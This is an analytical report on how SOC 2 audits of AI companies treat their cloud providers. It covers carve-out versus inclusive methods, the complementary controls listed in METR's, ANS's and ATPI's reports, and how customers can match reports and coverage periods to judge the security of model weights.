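Schneider Downs lists situations that suit each method, and an AI company on a hyperscaler fits both lists. The carve-out method may be appropriate because the provider has a report that management can review. The inclusive method may be appropriate if the provider's services are so extensive that leaving out its controls would make the report less useful. The second reason is strong for a company that runs its whole service on rented machines, though companies seem to give it little weight.

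The argument about waste is persuasive for most customers. If 5,000 customers each sent an auditor to the same provider for three days a year, that would be 15,000 days of visits, or an average of about 41 auditors on the provider's premises each day, many testing the same locks. The visits would also bring thousands of outsiders into buildings where the provider restricts access.

Repeated testing might not produce better evidence, because an accounting firm that examines a provider every year will probably know its systems better than a new auditor with three days. Linford & Co calls an inclusive report stronger because one document covers all the relevant controls and the tests of each. That helps the reader, but only if the customer's auditor tests the provider as thoroughly as the provider's own auditor does.

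This argument is much weaker if the provider makes an exception for a few customers. Only a handful of companies hold frontier model weights. If five of them each sent auditors for three days a year, the provider would host 15 days of visits annually. Even a much longer examination would cost little compared with what these companies spend on computing. The provider might worry more about precedent, since banks and hospitals could ask for the same treatment.

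The evidence that hyperscalers would refuse to admit a customer's auditor is mostly indirect. Schellman, an accounting firm, says suppliers generally don't want the trouble or expense of taking part in a customer's audit. The firm is drawing on its experience with suppliers of all sizes, but a provider with thousands of customers has even more reason to refuse.

Such a refusal is a business decision, and the law can change it. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. Their contracts for technology services that support critical functions must give the firm, or a third party it appoints, the right to inspect and audit the supplier. A cloud provider that wants this business has to accept those terms, but the act lets the two sides agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect the rights of other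 clients.

A right to audit still requires much less of a provider than an inclusive SOC 2 report, because the provider doesn't have to sign an assertion for its customer's report or let the customer share the results with others. But it shows that a provider can give a customer's auditor access when enough business depends on it.

The last reason, that readers can obtain the provider's report, is largely true for business customers because almost any company can open an account with a hyperscaler.

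Access to Brandt's report doesn't help a customer who never reads it or can't tell which parts apply. The carve-out method saves auditors from testing the same controls many times, but if Halden has 2,000 business customers, each of them has to find Brandt's report, read it and match it to Halden's. An inclusive report would spare them most of this work.

These reasons justify carving out a hyperscaler's shared controls, as long as its own report covers them and the reader can see that report. They are much weaker reasons for carving out controls that the provider operates for a single customer, because no other customer's auditor would test those controls.

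### Could a very large customer bargain for inclusion?

Suppose Halden grows and rents four entire Brandt data centers for ten years. Halden's auditor could test the guards and badge readers there without repeating work for other tenants or disturbing their equipment. Halden would also be one of Brandt's most valuable customers. Linford & Co cites AICPA guidance that the inclusive method is easier if the two companies are related or have a contract that provides for an inclusive description. Halden should therefore ask for that provision before it signs the lease, when it has more bargaining power.

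An inclusive report on the four buildings could cover who enters them, how Brandt vets and supervises technicians, how it destroys failed disks and who may change the machines' firmware. These controls matter for model weights because someone with physical access to the machines might steal a disk or tamper with an accelerator.

Brandt would probably run the buildings with the same login system, software updates and monitoring team as the rest of its cloud. An intruder who took over the update system might reach Halden's accelerators without going near the buildings. If Halden's report included these shared systems, Brandt would have to let Halden's auditor examine the core of its business, but without them the report would not cover one of the routes a capable attacker would be most likely to try.

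Halden could try to include Brandt's dedicated buildings and carve out its shared systems. Schneider Downs describes choosing different methods for different suppliers, which is not quite the same as using both methods for one supplier. Halden and its auditor would have to explain the division clearly, or customers could think the report covers everything at Brandt. The split would be easier to explain if a separate Brandt subsidiary operated the buildings.

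Brandt would have reasons to resist even this smaller request. Its failures would appear in a report that Halden distributes, and other large customers might ask for the same terms. If Brandt also developed its own AI models, as Google, Microsoft and Amazon do, it would give a competitor's auditor a close view of how it runs its clusters.

Halden might not want an inclusive report either. It would have to pay for a longer examination and explain Brandt's exceptions to its own customers. Those customers mostly ask about their data, so the extra work on the weights might not win Halden any business. Halden might prefer to use its bargaining power to get a lower price or earlier chip delivery. It could also ask for something simpler, such as a separate report in which Brandt's auditor examines the dedicated buildings against Brandt's promises to Halden.

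An inclusive report on the physical controls of a dedicated cluster therefore looks feasible if the customer is large enough and insists on it early, but one covering everything at a hyperscaler that could expose the model weights looks much less likely.

No publicly known SOC 2 report of a customer covers AWS, Azure or Google Cloud by the inclusive method. This is weak evidence about private agreements, because most SOC 2 reports are confidential. Still, an AI company that had persuaded one of these providers to take part would have good reason to tell its customers. Accounting firms' descriptions of the method also give little reason to expect many undisclosed cases.

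## Complementary subservice organization controls in AI organizations' reports

In a carve-out report, management lists the controls it relies on the cloud provider to operate, called complementary subservice organization controls (CSOCs). The auditor's opinion is conditional on these controls, which the auditor has not tested, so how much a reader can conclude depends on how management drew up the list and whether it omits anything important.

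### How management derives a CSOC

Management takes the trust services criteria one at a time and asks which part of each it cannot meet with its own controls. It then states the type of control it assumes the supplier operates to cover that part. For Halden, the imaginary company that sells access to a language model and runs everything on Brandt Cloud, a few of the answers might look like this:

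| Criterion | What Halden does | What Halden assumes Brandt does |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.1, logical access | Decides which employees and programs may read its files | Enforces those permissions and keeps other customers out |
| CC6.4, physical access | Nothing | Restricts entry to its data centers |
| CC6.5, disposal | Deletes files it no longer needs | Destroys failed disks |
| CC7.2, monitoring | Watches its own logs | Watches the host machines, which Halden cannot see |
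| CC8.1, changes | Reviews its own code | Tests and approves changes to the virtualization software |

The third column contains the CSOCs. Management has to list only the Brandt controls that Halden needs to meet a criterion. Brandt's badge checks belong there because Halden couldn't meet CC6.4 without them. Management can leave out Brandt's dashboard of monthly costs because losing it wouldn't affect Halden's security.

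According to Schneider Downs, CSOCs must be specific to the services the company's system provides. The description must also make clear that the supplier is responsible for these controls, and that the company can meet the criteria only if the controls are well designed and, in a Type 2 examination, work throughout the period. The firm's examples include "general IT controls" over a supplier's processing. Accountants use that term for matters such as who can log in and how software changes get approved, so CSOCs can cover a supplier's software as well as its buildings.

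A CSOC for software is easier to overlook than one for a building. Halden has no control of its own to write under CC6.4, so the gap is obvious. Under CC6.1, it can write that managers approve every access request and review permissions each quarter. That entry looks complete, but the permissions are settings in Brandt's software and protect nothing if the software fails to enforce them. To notice this, management has to ask what each of its own controls depends on.

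Complementary user entity controls (CUECs) are the equivalent assumptions about customers. Halden might assume that its customers keep their access keys secret and tell it when an employee with an administrator's account leaves. A customer who reads this can check its own practice and correct it. The same customer can't check whether Brandt destroys its disks, so it needs evidence from someone else. (Halden is in turn a customer of Brandt, so the CUECs in Brandt's own report apply to Halden.)

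### The logic of a conditional opinion

Halden's auditor tests whether Halden's controls worked. The auditor also judges whether those controls, together with the ones Halden assumed at Brandt, would be enough to meet the criteria. The auditor doesn't test whether the assumed controls worked, and so concludes only that Halden met the criteria if they did.

If Brandt's badge readers were broken for the whole year, C would be false, but the auditor's opinion would still be correct as written, because it never covered that situation.

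Some purely illustrative numbers show how much the condition matters. Suppose a customer reads the results of the auditor's tests and is 95 percent confident in S. From what it knows of Brandt, it is 80 percent confident in C. The confidence it can have in both together is at least:

P(S and C) ≥ P(S) + P(C) − 1 = 0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75

The formula works because S has a 5 percent chance of being false and C a 20 percent chance. In the worst case, these failures never coincide, so the chance that at least one occurs is 25 percent, and the confidence in both S and C is 75 percent. If the failures are unrelated, that confidence is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 percent. If Halden's controls fail only when Brandt's fail too, it is 80 percent, which is the highest it can be because the customer is only 80 percent confident in C.

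More testing at Halden would therefore help very little. If it raised the customer's confidence in S to 99 percent, the guaranteed minimum would rise from 75 to 79 percent, still under the ceiling of 80. If the customer instead found better evidence about Brandt and became 95 percent confident in C, the minimum would rise to 90 percent. A customer who knows nothing about Brandt can't put a useful minimum on the combined figure, however good Halden's test results are.

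This calculation assumes that S and C together are enough to meet the criteria, which they may not be if management left a necessary control off the list. If the customer is 90 percent confident that the list is complete, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.90 − 2, or 65 percent. The auditor's opinion that the controls are suitably designed covers the list's completeness, but it relies on judgment, so a reader who notices an obvious gap has good reason to be less confident.

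The condition itself is not a sign of trouble. The AICPA's guide for auditors contains model wording for this kind of report, under the heading *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination*, which probably explains why accounting firms express the condition in nearly identical terms. The list of controls that the condition refers to differs from one report to another.

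### METR's two assumptions about AWS

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) contains a full list of complementary subservice organization controls, which is rarely available to read for an AI organization that runs on a hyperscaler. METR evaluates models that other organizations develop, so the report does not show how any developer protects its own weights. METR's platform runs the evaluations, sends requests to models through an internal proxy service and stores the logs and results. The sensitive information METR describes includes the performance, identity and even the existence of unreleased models.

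METR's management lists two CSOCs for AWS:

- AWS is responsible for the physical security of the data centers that host METR's infrastructure (CC6.4).
- AWS is responsible for destroying the physical assets that host the production environment (CC6.5).

Under CC6.4, METR lists no controls of its own and assigns the whole criterion to AWS. Under CC6.5, it leaves the production hardware to AWS and lists four controls of its own, such as having electronic media with confidential information purged or destroyed and obtaining a certificate for each device. For the other 31 security criteria, METR lists only its own controls.

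The list does not mention how AWS isolates METR's machines from those of other customers, limits its staff's access to METR's data, or controls changes to its software, though METR depends on all three. METR's description names eleven AWS services that the platform uses, including storage, databases, logging and permission management. METR assigns employees access by role and reviews it every quarter, but it relies on AWS's software to refuse requests from anyone without permission.

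Elsewhere in the description, METR relies on suppliers in ways that are also missing from the CSOCs. Management writes that AWS is responsible for "designing and configuring the METR processing system architecture within AWS". Taken literally, this would mean METR depends heavily on AWS, but it is more likely loose drafting, because METR also describes defining its infrastructure in code and having a second person approve each change.

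METR uses a platform-as-a-service, in which a supplier runs the underlying machines and network, partly to avoid the complexity of monitoring and configuring a network itself. METR says this service provides "an effective firewall around all METR application containers" and automatically replaces containers that fail, but it doesn't name the supplier in that passage. If the supplier is AWS, the firewall is an AWS control that belongs on the list of complementary subservice organization controls. If it is another company, that company looks like a subservice organization that METR has not identified. METR has its own firewall controls, including a yearly review of the rules, but those rules work only if the supplier's software applies them.

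METR also says it uses Auth0 for identity and access management and Datadog for monitoring and threat detection. An identity service is usually a subservice organization, but METR identifies only AWS as one. Management may have judged that another control, such as the private network that users must join before they can reach the platform, would still stop someone who forged a login at Auth0. METR doesn't explain its reasoning, so a business partner would have to ask for it.

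The omissions change what the auditor's conclusion covers. Suppose an AWS engineer misused their access to copy METR's evaluation logs from storage, while AWS's guards did their job, AWS destroyed every failed disk, and METR's own controls all worked. Every condition in the opinion would be met, yet the logs would still have leaked. If METR had listed AWS's controls over staff access as a CSOC, the opinion would have depended on a condition that was not met. A short list therefore makes the auditor's conclusion sound stronger, because it depends on fewer assumptions, although the auditor has no more evidence for it.

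Encrypting the logs before uploading them could limit the damage in this example. METR mentions such client-side encryption among the methods it has used for collaborators' sensitive data.

An auditor might accept a list of two controls because DC 7 requires only the types of controls and, according to Baker Tilly, a company's controls need only meet the criteria materially. METR's management also reviews AWS's SOC 2 report every year, analyzes the risks of using AWS at least annually and monitors AWS's services in its daily work. Management may think these checks cover the rest of AWS's controls, which is a sensible way for an organization of about thirty people to supervise such a large cloud provider.

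But METR can make its annual review as broad as it likes, whereas the CSOC list is meant to inform other people about what METR needs from AWS. A partner who checked the list against AWS's own report would look up the locks and the destruction of disks, and could reasonably think the check was complete.

This is a Type 1 report, so the auditor tested neither S nor C. METR lists no complementary user entity controls (CUECs), which is plausible because only METR's own staff operate the platform.

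### How two companies on Azure wrote their lists

METR's list could be unusually short, so we compare it with lists from two British companies that do not develop AI. ANS sells cloud hosting and related services, and ATPI arranges business travel. Their full SOC 2 reports are available online, and both carve out Microsoft Azure.

ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers August 2024 to July 2025. Management assumes five controls at Azure, all of them physical:

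- Microsoft has procedures to restrict entry to the data center to authorized people.
- Visitors and others with temporary access go through a security check.
- Microsoft's data center managers review physical access every quarter.
- Devices such as card readers, biometric scanners and locked cabinets keep others out.
- Security staff monitor the building around the clock.

ATPI's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), which covers December 2024 to February 2025, lists the same five security controls in almost the same words. Both companies assign them to CC6.4 and CC7.2, the criterion on monitoring for signs of attacks, disasters and errors.

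| | METR | ANS | ATPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carved-out cloud provider | AWS | Azure | Azure |
| Type | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 2 |
| Date or period | August 1, 2025 | Twelve months to July 2025 | Three months to February 2025 |
| Categories | Security | Security | Security and availability |
| Security CSOCs for the cloud provider | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Availability CSOCs for the cloud provider | Not applicable | Not applicable | 11 |
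| CUECs | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The two Azure lists are more useful than METR's in that they describe specific controls. An auditor can test whether "physical access is reviewed quarterly", and a reader can look for that control in Microsoft's report. METR states only that AWS is responsible for physical security. However, METR includes the destruction of hardware, which both Azure lists omit even though ANS and ATPI presumably depend on Microsoft to destroy its disks.

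None of the three organizations lists a security CSOC for the cloud provider's software. The omission is most striking for ATPI, which finished moving its virtual desktops from Citrix to Azure Virtual Desktop in December 2024, the first month of its audit period. ATPI uses these desktops for controlled access to its systems, so its access control depends partly on Microsoft's software, but the security controls it assumes at Azure still concern only the building.

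ATPI and its auditor did not limit CSOCs to physical controls. For availability, ATPI assumes eleven further controls at Azure, several of which concern software, such as automatically replicating customers' data and restoring services after a failure. It also carves out TripStax, a supplier of travel software, and assumes that TripStax lets only authorized people put changes into production and has a second person review the code first. ATPI lists no such control for Azure, although Microsoft's engineers change Azure's software too and a bad change there could expose ATPI's data just as easily.

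This fits the idea that companies tend to list the controls they obviously lack. ATPI can't approve changes to TripStax's application, so it would have had little to write under CC8.1 for that part of its system. For Azure, it could describe its own settings and approvals, and its dependence on Microsoft's underlying software is easier to miss.

Templates probably play a part too. The accounting firm A-LIGN examined both ANS and ATPI, so the two lists are not independent evidence of what companies normally do. According to Schneider Downs, management may ask the auditor for help presenting CSOCs, and the auditor can supply examples from other companies' reports. Some of ATPI's wording seems to come from Microsoft, since it refers to a "Datacenter Management team" and to "Data Protection Services", an internal group that backs up data.

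Borrowing Microsoft's wording makes it easier to find the matching control in Microsoft's report, but it also lets management copy a standard list without working out what its own system needs. The CUECs suggest that this happens. ANS and ATPI have the same seven, with only the company's name changed, although ANS hosts servers and ATPI books flights. One is that customers should prepare their own disaster recovery plans. That is good advice, but ANS's report covers only security, and it is hard to see which security criterion ANS would fail to meet if a customer had no such plan.

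ANS is also imprecise about which facilities the assumptions apply to. ANS describes its main system for Microsoft Dynamics, a business software package, as running in Azure's UK data centers, but the sentence that excludes Azure from the examination refers to "the Azure East facilities". A customer would have to ask ANS whether these are the same places.

The tests A-LIGN did perform show why it matters that nobody tested the CSOCs. ANS's management described its system as requiring employees to acknowledge the employee handbook and code of conduct every year. A-LIGN sampled 25 current employees and found that none had done so. At ATPI, two of five new employees in the sample had not acknowledged the handbook when they were hired. These are minor failures, and A-LIGN gave both companies clean opinions. But the failure at ANS came to light only because an auditor asked for the records. If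 Microsoft had skipped one of its quarterly access reviews, A-LIGN's examination could not have revealed it.

These three reports show that a carve-out report can get a clean opinion when the security controls in its CSOC list cover only the provider's buildings and hardware. They don't show how common such lists are among AI developers, because the sample is small and comes from only two auditors, and organizations whose reports are public may differ from those that keep them confidential.

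The criteria these lists refer to may soon change. The AICPA's October 2026 draft would combine overlapping criteria and remove some others, according to Umesh, so a criterion such as CC6.4 may be changed or removed. Because companies could adopt the new criteria early, an AI company and its cloud provider might for a while have reports based on different versions. A reader would then have to match the CSOCs by their content instead of their numbers.

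### What OpenAI and Anthropic have made public

The most detailed public evidence of how a leading AI developer has treated its cloud provider is OpenAI's SOC 3 report for October to December 2022, which has circulated as a reposted copy. The report carves out Azure. It refers to the types of CSOCs as though it presents them, but lists no separate controls under the heading for them. The auditor's opinion therefore depends on assumptions that readers can't identify from the report.

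This is less surprising in a SOC 3 report than it would be in a SOC 2 report, and OpenAI may well have given its customers a proper list in its SOC 2 report. The 2022 report is also a poor guide to OpenAI's current arrangements, because it covers a three-month period from four years ago and OpenAI's products have changed a lot since.

OpenAI restricts its current SOC 2 report, which runs to June 30, 2026, to authenticated users. On the public pages of its trust portal, it does not state which suppliers it treats as subservice organizations, which method it uses for them or what controls it assumes they operate.

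Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II among its credentials on a public help page and invites customers to request copies of the reports through its trust portal. The page does not include the period or categories the reports cover, or any mention of subservice organizations.

Companies rarely use the inclusive method, so both developers probably carve out their cloud providers, but neither has confirmed this publicly. If OpenAI uses the carve-out method, its CSOC list should be longer than METR's, because its report also covers availability, confidentiality and privacy. ATPI's list grew from five controls at Azure to sixteen when availability was included, but most of the additional controls concerned keeping the service running and recovering data, and would do little to stop someone from copying a model.

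A customer with access to either developer's report can settle these questions in a few minutes by reading the part of the description on subservice organizations. If the security controls listed there cover only physical access and disk disposal, the customer should ask the developer what it assumes about the provider's software and staff, and why the list omits those assumptions.

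## Joining an AI company's report to its cloud provider's report

When an AI company carves out its cloud provider, customers have to join the company's SOC 2 report to the provider's. This means checking the complementary subservice organization controls (CSOCs) in the AI company's report against the tests of the provider's controls, and any complementary user entity controls (CUECs) in the provider's report against the tests of the AI company's controls.

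A customer of Halden, the imaginary AI company that runs on Brandt Cloud, would go about it like this:

1. Obtain both reports and confirm that Brandt's covers the services and locations Halden uses.
2. Take each CSOC in Halden's report, find the matching control in Brandt's, and read how the auditor tested it and with what result.
3. Take each CUEC in Brandt's report and look for a tested control in Halden's.
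4. Compare the periods that the reports cover.
5. Read all the exceptions in both reports, including those for controls that appear on neither list.

Matching the CSOCs takes judgment, because a CSOC is usually one broad sentence and the provider's controls are narrow. For example, Halden assumes that Brandt lets only authorized people into its data centers. Brandt's report might list separate controls for badge readers, fingerprint scanners, quarterly access reviews and the badges of departing staff. If the auditor tested all of these and found no exceptions, the customer has good evidence for the CSOC. If the auditor tested the readers but never checked whether Brandt cancels old badges, the match is only partial, because a former technician might still be able to walk in.

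AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1 and 2 reports are now available in OSCAL* (2026) announced versions of the reports in OSCAL, a machine-readable format from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A program could use these to list every AWS control under a given criterion in seconds, but someone still has to decide whether those controls together cover what the AI company assumed.

### A match that anyone can try

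METR's two complementary subservice organization controls (CSOCs), which it relies on AWS to carry out, are guarding AWS's data centers and destroying the hardware that hosts METR's platform. Anyone can try to match them against AWS's public SOC 3 report.

In its SOC 3 report for the year to September 2024, AWS describes how it retires storage devices. It follows techniques from a US government guideline on wiping and destroying media, and keeps each device under its control until that is done. This fits METR's assumption about hardware well, but a SOC 3 report contains no tests to go with the description. For physical security, AWS refers to "Section III of this report", which presumably means a section of the longer SOC 2 report. The public reader is left with a general statement and the auditor's overall opinion. (For METR's date of August 1, 2025, the reader would also need a later edition.)

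The AWS report is more useful on matters that METR left off its list. AWS explains that its virtualization software keeps customers away from machines not assigned to them. It also says that its employees have no tools for retrieving customers' encryption keys from the special hardware that holds them, and that no one can change that hardware's software alone. An AI company's customers should therefore make their own list of what the company needs from its provider, and look up those controls as well as the CSOCs.

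Reading the provider's report can help even when the AI company has made no commitment about its model weights. The AI company is a customer of AWS, and AWS defines customer content to include any data that a customer transfers to it for storage or processing, which includes a weights file in the AI company's storage account. AWS commits to restricting unauthorized access to customers' data from inside and outside AWS, so its auditor judged AWS's controls against a commitment that covers the weights.

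### What the provider leaves to its customers

Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 Report* on Azure, for the year to September 2024, ends with about seventy responsibilities that Microsoft assumes its customers have taken on. Many concern products that an AI company may not use, such as private network connections or business software, but others directly affect the security of a weights file. Customers must remove the accounts of people who leave, choose between public and signed access to stored data, decide whether to encrypt data that Azure doesn't encrypt by default, and harden the images they use to start virtual machines.

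For each of these, a customer of an AI company on Azure would look for a test in the AI company's report. To check the first, the auditor might have compared a sample of departure dates with the dates access ended. To check the second, the auditor might have inspected the storage accounts' settings and confirmed that none allowed public access. If the report contains no such test, the customer should ask the AI company how it handles the matter, because Microsoft's auditor didn't examine it.

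Microsoft adds that these responsibilities "are not required to meet the criteria", and lists them in a part of the report on which the auditor gives no opinion, so strictly speaking they are not conditions of the opinion on Azure. This is reasonable, since Microsoft promises to enforce the settings its customers choose and can do so even when a customer chooses badly. But it also means Azure's controls can all work while an AI company leaves its model weights in a publicly readable storage account.

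AWS's SOC 3 report has no such list and refers customers to AWS's website and customer agreement for their responsibilities. AWS's management also asserts that its controls were effective, without making this conditional on anything customers do. Someone with only the SOC 3 report can't do this half of the matching.

### Services, regions and storage

The weights of a large model typically pass through several cloud services, and AWS's 2024 report includes its products for all of them: bulk storage (S3), machines with accelerators (EC2), a fast file system that feeds those machines (FSx), and a service that manages encryption keys (KMS). The report also covers SageMaker, AWS's service for building and running models, except for its Studio Lab feature and the outside workforces available through it. AWS lists EC2 as one service with no breakdown by type of machine, so the list doesn't show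 whether the auditor sampled any machines with accelerators.

Google Cloud's *SOC 2* page has a similar list, which includes Compute Engine for machines, Cloud Storage, the fast file systems Managed Lustre and Parallelstore, and a key management service. The list doesn't name the TPU, Google's own accelerator. Google may count TPUs as part of Compute Engine, so the omission doesn't prove that they are out of scope, but a customer whose AI supplier relies on them should ask whether they are covered. Google also issues separate SOC 2 reports for some products, including Bare Metal Solution, through which customers rent whole physical machines.

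Azure's report lists the services it covers. Microsoft warns that different audits may cover different services, so a service in scope for another certification isn't necessarily in scope for SOC 2. The two companies' reports may also cover different categories of criteria. Microsoft's report for 2024 covered security, availability, processing integrity and confidentiality for Azure as a whole, but only security and availability for its data centers. It had no privacy criteria to match those in an AI company's report that covers privacy.

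Locations need the same check. In AWS's 2024 report, the Calgary and Tel Aviv regions were in scope only from February 15, so the auditor's conclusions didn't apply to them for the first four and a half months of the year the report covered. According to AWS's *SOC* page, the company adds new regions at the next available review cycle. This delay matters particularly to AI companies because much of the capacity they rent is new, and a model can run in a region before any auditor has examined that region for a SOC report.

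A site that serves only a few customers can still be in a provider's general report. AWS's 2024 list includes several "Dedicated Local Zones", which AWS notes may not be available to all customers. An AI company with its own cluster could therefore ask its provider to add the site to the general report, which would be far simpler than negotiating an inclusive report. But a separate cloud may have its own SOC 2 report, as the AWS European Sovereign Cloud does. That cloud opened in January 2026 and is physically and logically separate from AWS's other regions. AWS describes its report as covering the design and implementation of controls, which suggests a Type 1 report with no tests over a period.

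The last check on scope is whether the provider carves out its own suppliers. AWS's management mentions no carved-out suppliers in its 2024 assertion. Microsoft lists no subservice organizations, although it describes Azure as running on "Microsoft and third-party managed datacenters". In the scope of a business continuity certificate, Google (2025) separates data centers it owns from ones it operates but a vendor owns. Google may well control physical access at the vendor-owned sites itself. It is less clear who controls access at a data center that a third party manages for Microsoft, and an AI company that stores weights there should find out.

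### Reading the exceptions

Microsoft's *SOC 2 Type 2 overview* tells customers to find exceptions in Azure's report by searching for "Management Response". The 2024 report has three exceptions and a clean opinion from Deloitte, Microsoft's auditor.

One exception concerns a rule that a second person must approve every code change before it enters the production build. Microsoft's management discovered that a developer with two accounts could submit a change from one and approve it from the other, then searched all the changes in scope and found 36 such cases. Microsoft replied that these changes were planned in advance and had passed a further approval before deployment, and that it has since added automatic alerts.

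This failure is much more worrying for customers' data than an unsigned handbook, because an employee who could slip code into a cloud's software might be able to reach many customers' machines. But customers who followed only the CSOCs could easily miss it. For example, the British hosting company ANS, whose audit period overlaps this Azure report's by two months, lists only physical controls at Azure. Someone checking ANS's list against the Azure report would read about guards, visitors and card readers, find nothing wrong, and never reach the rule on code changes.

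Another exception shows why management's replies are worth reading closely. Deloitte sampled 28 services and found one that had missed its annual security review, and Microsoft's internal auditors found another. Management's reply, however, refers to "the four services" that were late. There may be a simple explanation, but a customer could ask about the other two.

Some bad news appears only outside the test results. Deloitte's opinion letter includes an "emphasis of a matter", a paragraph that draws attention to something without changing the opinion. It concerns Midnight Blizzard, a state-sponsored group that stole passwords and other secrets from Microsoft and gained access to some of its source code. Microsoft told Deloitte that the intruders could not have used this access to change the production software, and that it had replaced or otherwise dealt with the stolen secrets. Deloitte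 inspected certain Microsoft-supplied lists of affected systems and found nothing that contradicted this account.

That is weaker support than a test of Microsoft's defenses would be, because Deloitte checked Microsoft's explanation against Microsoft's records. That paragraph of the report may also be the most important one for anyone worried about foreign intelligence services stealing model weights.

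### Lining up the periods

Suppose an AI company's examination covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, and the company carves out AWS. OpenAI's latest report covers the same period, but the example doesn't describe OpenAI's arrangements, because OpenAI doesn't publicly name the suppliers it carves out.

AWS's SOC 2 reports each cover twelve months and come out twice a year, so consecutive reports overlap by six months. To find how many days a report shares with the AI company's year, take the later of the two start dates and the earlier of the two end dates, and count the days between them, including both. For the AWS report that Jain, Murphy and Samuel, in *Fall 2025 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available*, announced, the shared period is July 1 to September 30, 2025, or 92 days. Adding the later reports gives:

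| AWS report | Days shared with the AI company's year | Days still uncovered by the reports so far |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2024 to September 30, 2025 | 92 | 273 |
| April 1, 2025 to March 31, 2026 | 274 | 91 |
| October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026 | 273 | 0 |

The days in the middle column can't be added up to get total coverage, because the reports overlap. The first two reports share 92 and 274 days with the AI company's year, but the second report's 274 days include the first report's 92. Adding them gives 366 days, more than a full year, even though neither report covers April, May or June 2026.

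The third report closes the gap, but AWS usually issues its reports nine to ten weeks after the period ends, so this one should be available in late November 2026. Customers who get the reports through another company may wait longer. Salesforce, which passes AWS's reports on to others, last updated its copies of the six most recent ones between 53 and 108 days after the periods ended. A customer who received the AI company's report in August or September 2026 could have matched at most 274 days then, and would need to finish the matching in December.

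The other two hyperscalers work to similar schedules, according to their own pages:

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-month periods end on | March 31 and September 30 | March 31 and September 30 | January 31, April 30, July 31 and October 31 |
| Usual wait for the SOC 2 report | Nine to ten weeks | About six weeks | About eight weeks |
| Bridge letters | Monthly | Quarterly | Monthly |
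| SOC 3 report | Public website | Public website | On request through a customer portal |

Azure's periods end on the same days as AWS's, so the calculation is the same. Google's quarterly reports fit the example better. The report for August 2025 to July 2026 covers 334 days of the AI company's year, and the one for May 2025 to April 2026 covers July 2025, the month the first one misses. On Google's schedule, a customer could have had both by late September 2026.

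An AI company that uses AWS or Azure could avoid most of this trouble by ending its own reporting period on March 31 or September 30. Waiting for the provider's report before finishing its review of the provider would also help, though customers may not want to wait.

Even with full coverage, some controls may not have been tested during the AI company's year. An auditor picks samples from the provider's twelve months, and some controls operate only once a year. If AWS ran an annual check in May 2025, before the AI company's year began, its auditor could still use that check as evidence for the report to March 2026. The next check might not come until May 2026. Counting days is a quick way to find gaps, and the test descriptions may show how much evidence there is for the days counted as covered.

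### Bridge letters

Providers offer bridge letters for the time since the period covered by their last report. Google Cloud defines them as attestations by the provider's management that summarize material changes or issues in its controls during that time. AWS calls its version a "Continued Operations Letter" and updates it in the first week of each month. Microsoft issues its letters at the start of each quarter to cover the previous three months. If the AI company in the example were on Azure, Microsoft's July letter would cover the 91 missing days, April 1 to June 30.

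A bridge letter is worth having but is much weaker than a report. The provider's management writes it, and nobody outside the provider tests the controls for it. It contains no samples or list of exceptions. A provider is unlikely to lie in a letter that so many large customers rely on, but management can only report problems that the provider has noticed. A provider tends to discover some problems, such as badges that stay active after technicians leave, when an auditor asks for the records.

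Customers should therefore distinguish the days covered by a letter from both the days an auditor tested and the days with no coverage at all. In the example, a customer in July 2026 would have 274 days covered by an auditor's report and 91 days covered only by management's letter. When the next report arrives, it replaces the letter, and the customer should check whether any exceptions fell in those 91 days. An exception that the letter left out would also be a reason to rely less on management's letters in future.

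### What the AI company's auditor does test

The AI company's auditor tests how the company monitors its cloud provider. For a hyperscaler, the main control is often a yearly review of the provider's SOC 2 report, and the auditor checks the record of that review.

Some numbers show how much weaker this is than a test of the provider. Suppose Brandt fails to cancel 8 percent of its departing technicians' badges on time. If Brandt's auditor samples 25 departures, the chance of catching at least one failure is:

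1 − 0.92²⁵ ≈ 0.88

Halden's auditor sees only Halden's record of its review, not the badge records. The problem can appear in that document only if Brandt's auditor found it and Halden's reviewer noticed it. If the reviewer notices four out of five such exceptions, the chance that Halden learns of the problem is 0.88 × 0.80, or about 70 percent.

Even then, the auditor would need to consider what Halden did about the problem. But they could record "no exceptions noted" for the test of the review itself while former technicians still had working badges.

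The review can also be out of date. If an AI company on AWS did its yearly review in January 2026, the newest AWS report covered the twelve months to September 2025, which overlaps the AI company's own year by only 92 days. The auditor could correctly find that the annual review took place on schedule, but evidence for three quarters of the year would be missing. Reviewing each AWS report as it comes out, with the bridge letters in between, would largely solve this.

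A review is better evidence when the reviewer answers specific questions. Schellman suggests asking whether the provider received an unqualified opinion, whether any exceptions would affect the company's service, and whether the company operates the CUECs in the provider's report effectively. A record of the answers, the services and regions in use, and the dates of the reports would save customers most of the matching they otherwise have to do themselves. The AI company is also better placed to do this matching, because it knows which parts of the cloud hold the weights. Customers should ask for this record, or at least a summary, before they start their own matching.

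### Who can get both reports

A business customer of an AI company has the best chance of obtaining both reports. It can get the AI company's report through that company's portal and the cloud provider's report from the provider, under a confidentiality agreement with each. AWS gives customers its SOC 2 report through a self-service portal called Artifact, and many of the AI company's customers will already have AWS accounts.

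The confidentiality terms on Salesforce's page may not clearly permit matching the two reports, because they allow a reader to use AWS's materials only to evaluate AWS's services for the reader's own company. A bank that buys access to a language model running on AWS is using AWS's services indirectly, so its lawyers could argue that the terms allow the matching, but a cautious bank might ask AWS first.

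In a note at the front of its 2024 report, Microsoft allows a company that builds its service on Azure to give the report to current and prospective customers. The company must explain in writing what Microsoft does for the service and keep a record of everyone who receives the report. If the same terms still apply, an AI company on Azure could send a prospective customer both its own report and Microsoft's.

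The public can get much less. AWS and Azure post their SOC 3 reports, and Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3* confirms that anyone may distribute Azure's freely. Google Cloud's *SOC 3* also calls its report public, but asks customers to request it through the same portal as the SOC 2 report. These reports don't help much without the AI company's list of CSOCs, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish.

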